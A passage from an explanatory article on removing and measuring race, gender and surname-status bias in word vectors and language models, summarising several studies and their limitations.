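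For each of race and gender, they found a direction u in the model's internal vectors and applied

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

at every layer and token, where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. With b set to 0, this is the neutralising step without rescaling. That simpler version badly damaged Gemma-3, while the midpoint version cut the gap to under 2.5 points in every test of four open models. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

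This success is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's result, because their classifier learned from the debiased vectors and could use any remaining clue, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited a finished model that couldn't learn new ones. Further training might bring the bias back, as it did in the coreference system that kept adjusting its vectors.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared eight recent language models' associations with Chilean surnames to their decisions. When forced to guess a person's school or university from the surname alone, the models scored elite surnames up to 62 points out of 100 higher for high status than common surnames. But when they scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference in most models. The correlation between the strength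 of a model's association and its bias in decisions was only 0.20.

With eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the study can't rule out a strong link. The decisions also showed little bias for the associations to predict. The applicants' profiles were tidy and synthetic, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that more realistic details could reveal bias that such tests miss.

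### Measuring without removing

Researchers who study stereotypes need the associations that debiasing removes. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest using word vectors to uncover implicit gender associations in a large body of text, much as psychologists use timed tests to uncover them in people. They still recommend debiased vectors for software.

Removing stereotyped associations can also discard legitimate information. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies that should survive debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On Wikipedia, the error rate rose from 8.7% with the original vectors to 18.8% with the best version of hard debiasing. Swapping words in the corpus didn't raise the error rate.

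Gonen and Goldberg's results are also a practical reason to keep the original vectors. Hard debiasing sets a word's component along the gender direction to zero even if its neighbours are stereotyped, so it removes the easiest sign of bias but leaves much of the stereotyped information in place. Someone building a hiring tool could keep the original vectors to measure bias, check the bias scores for frequency errors, and test the tool's decisions separately with matched applications.
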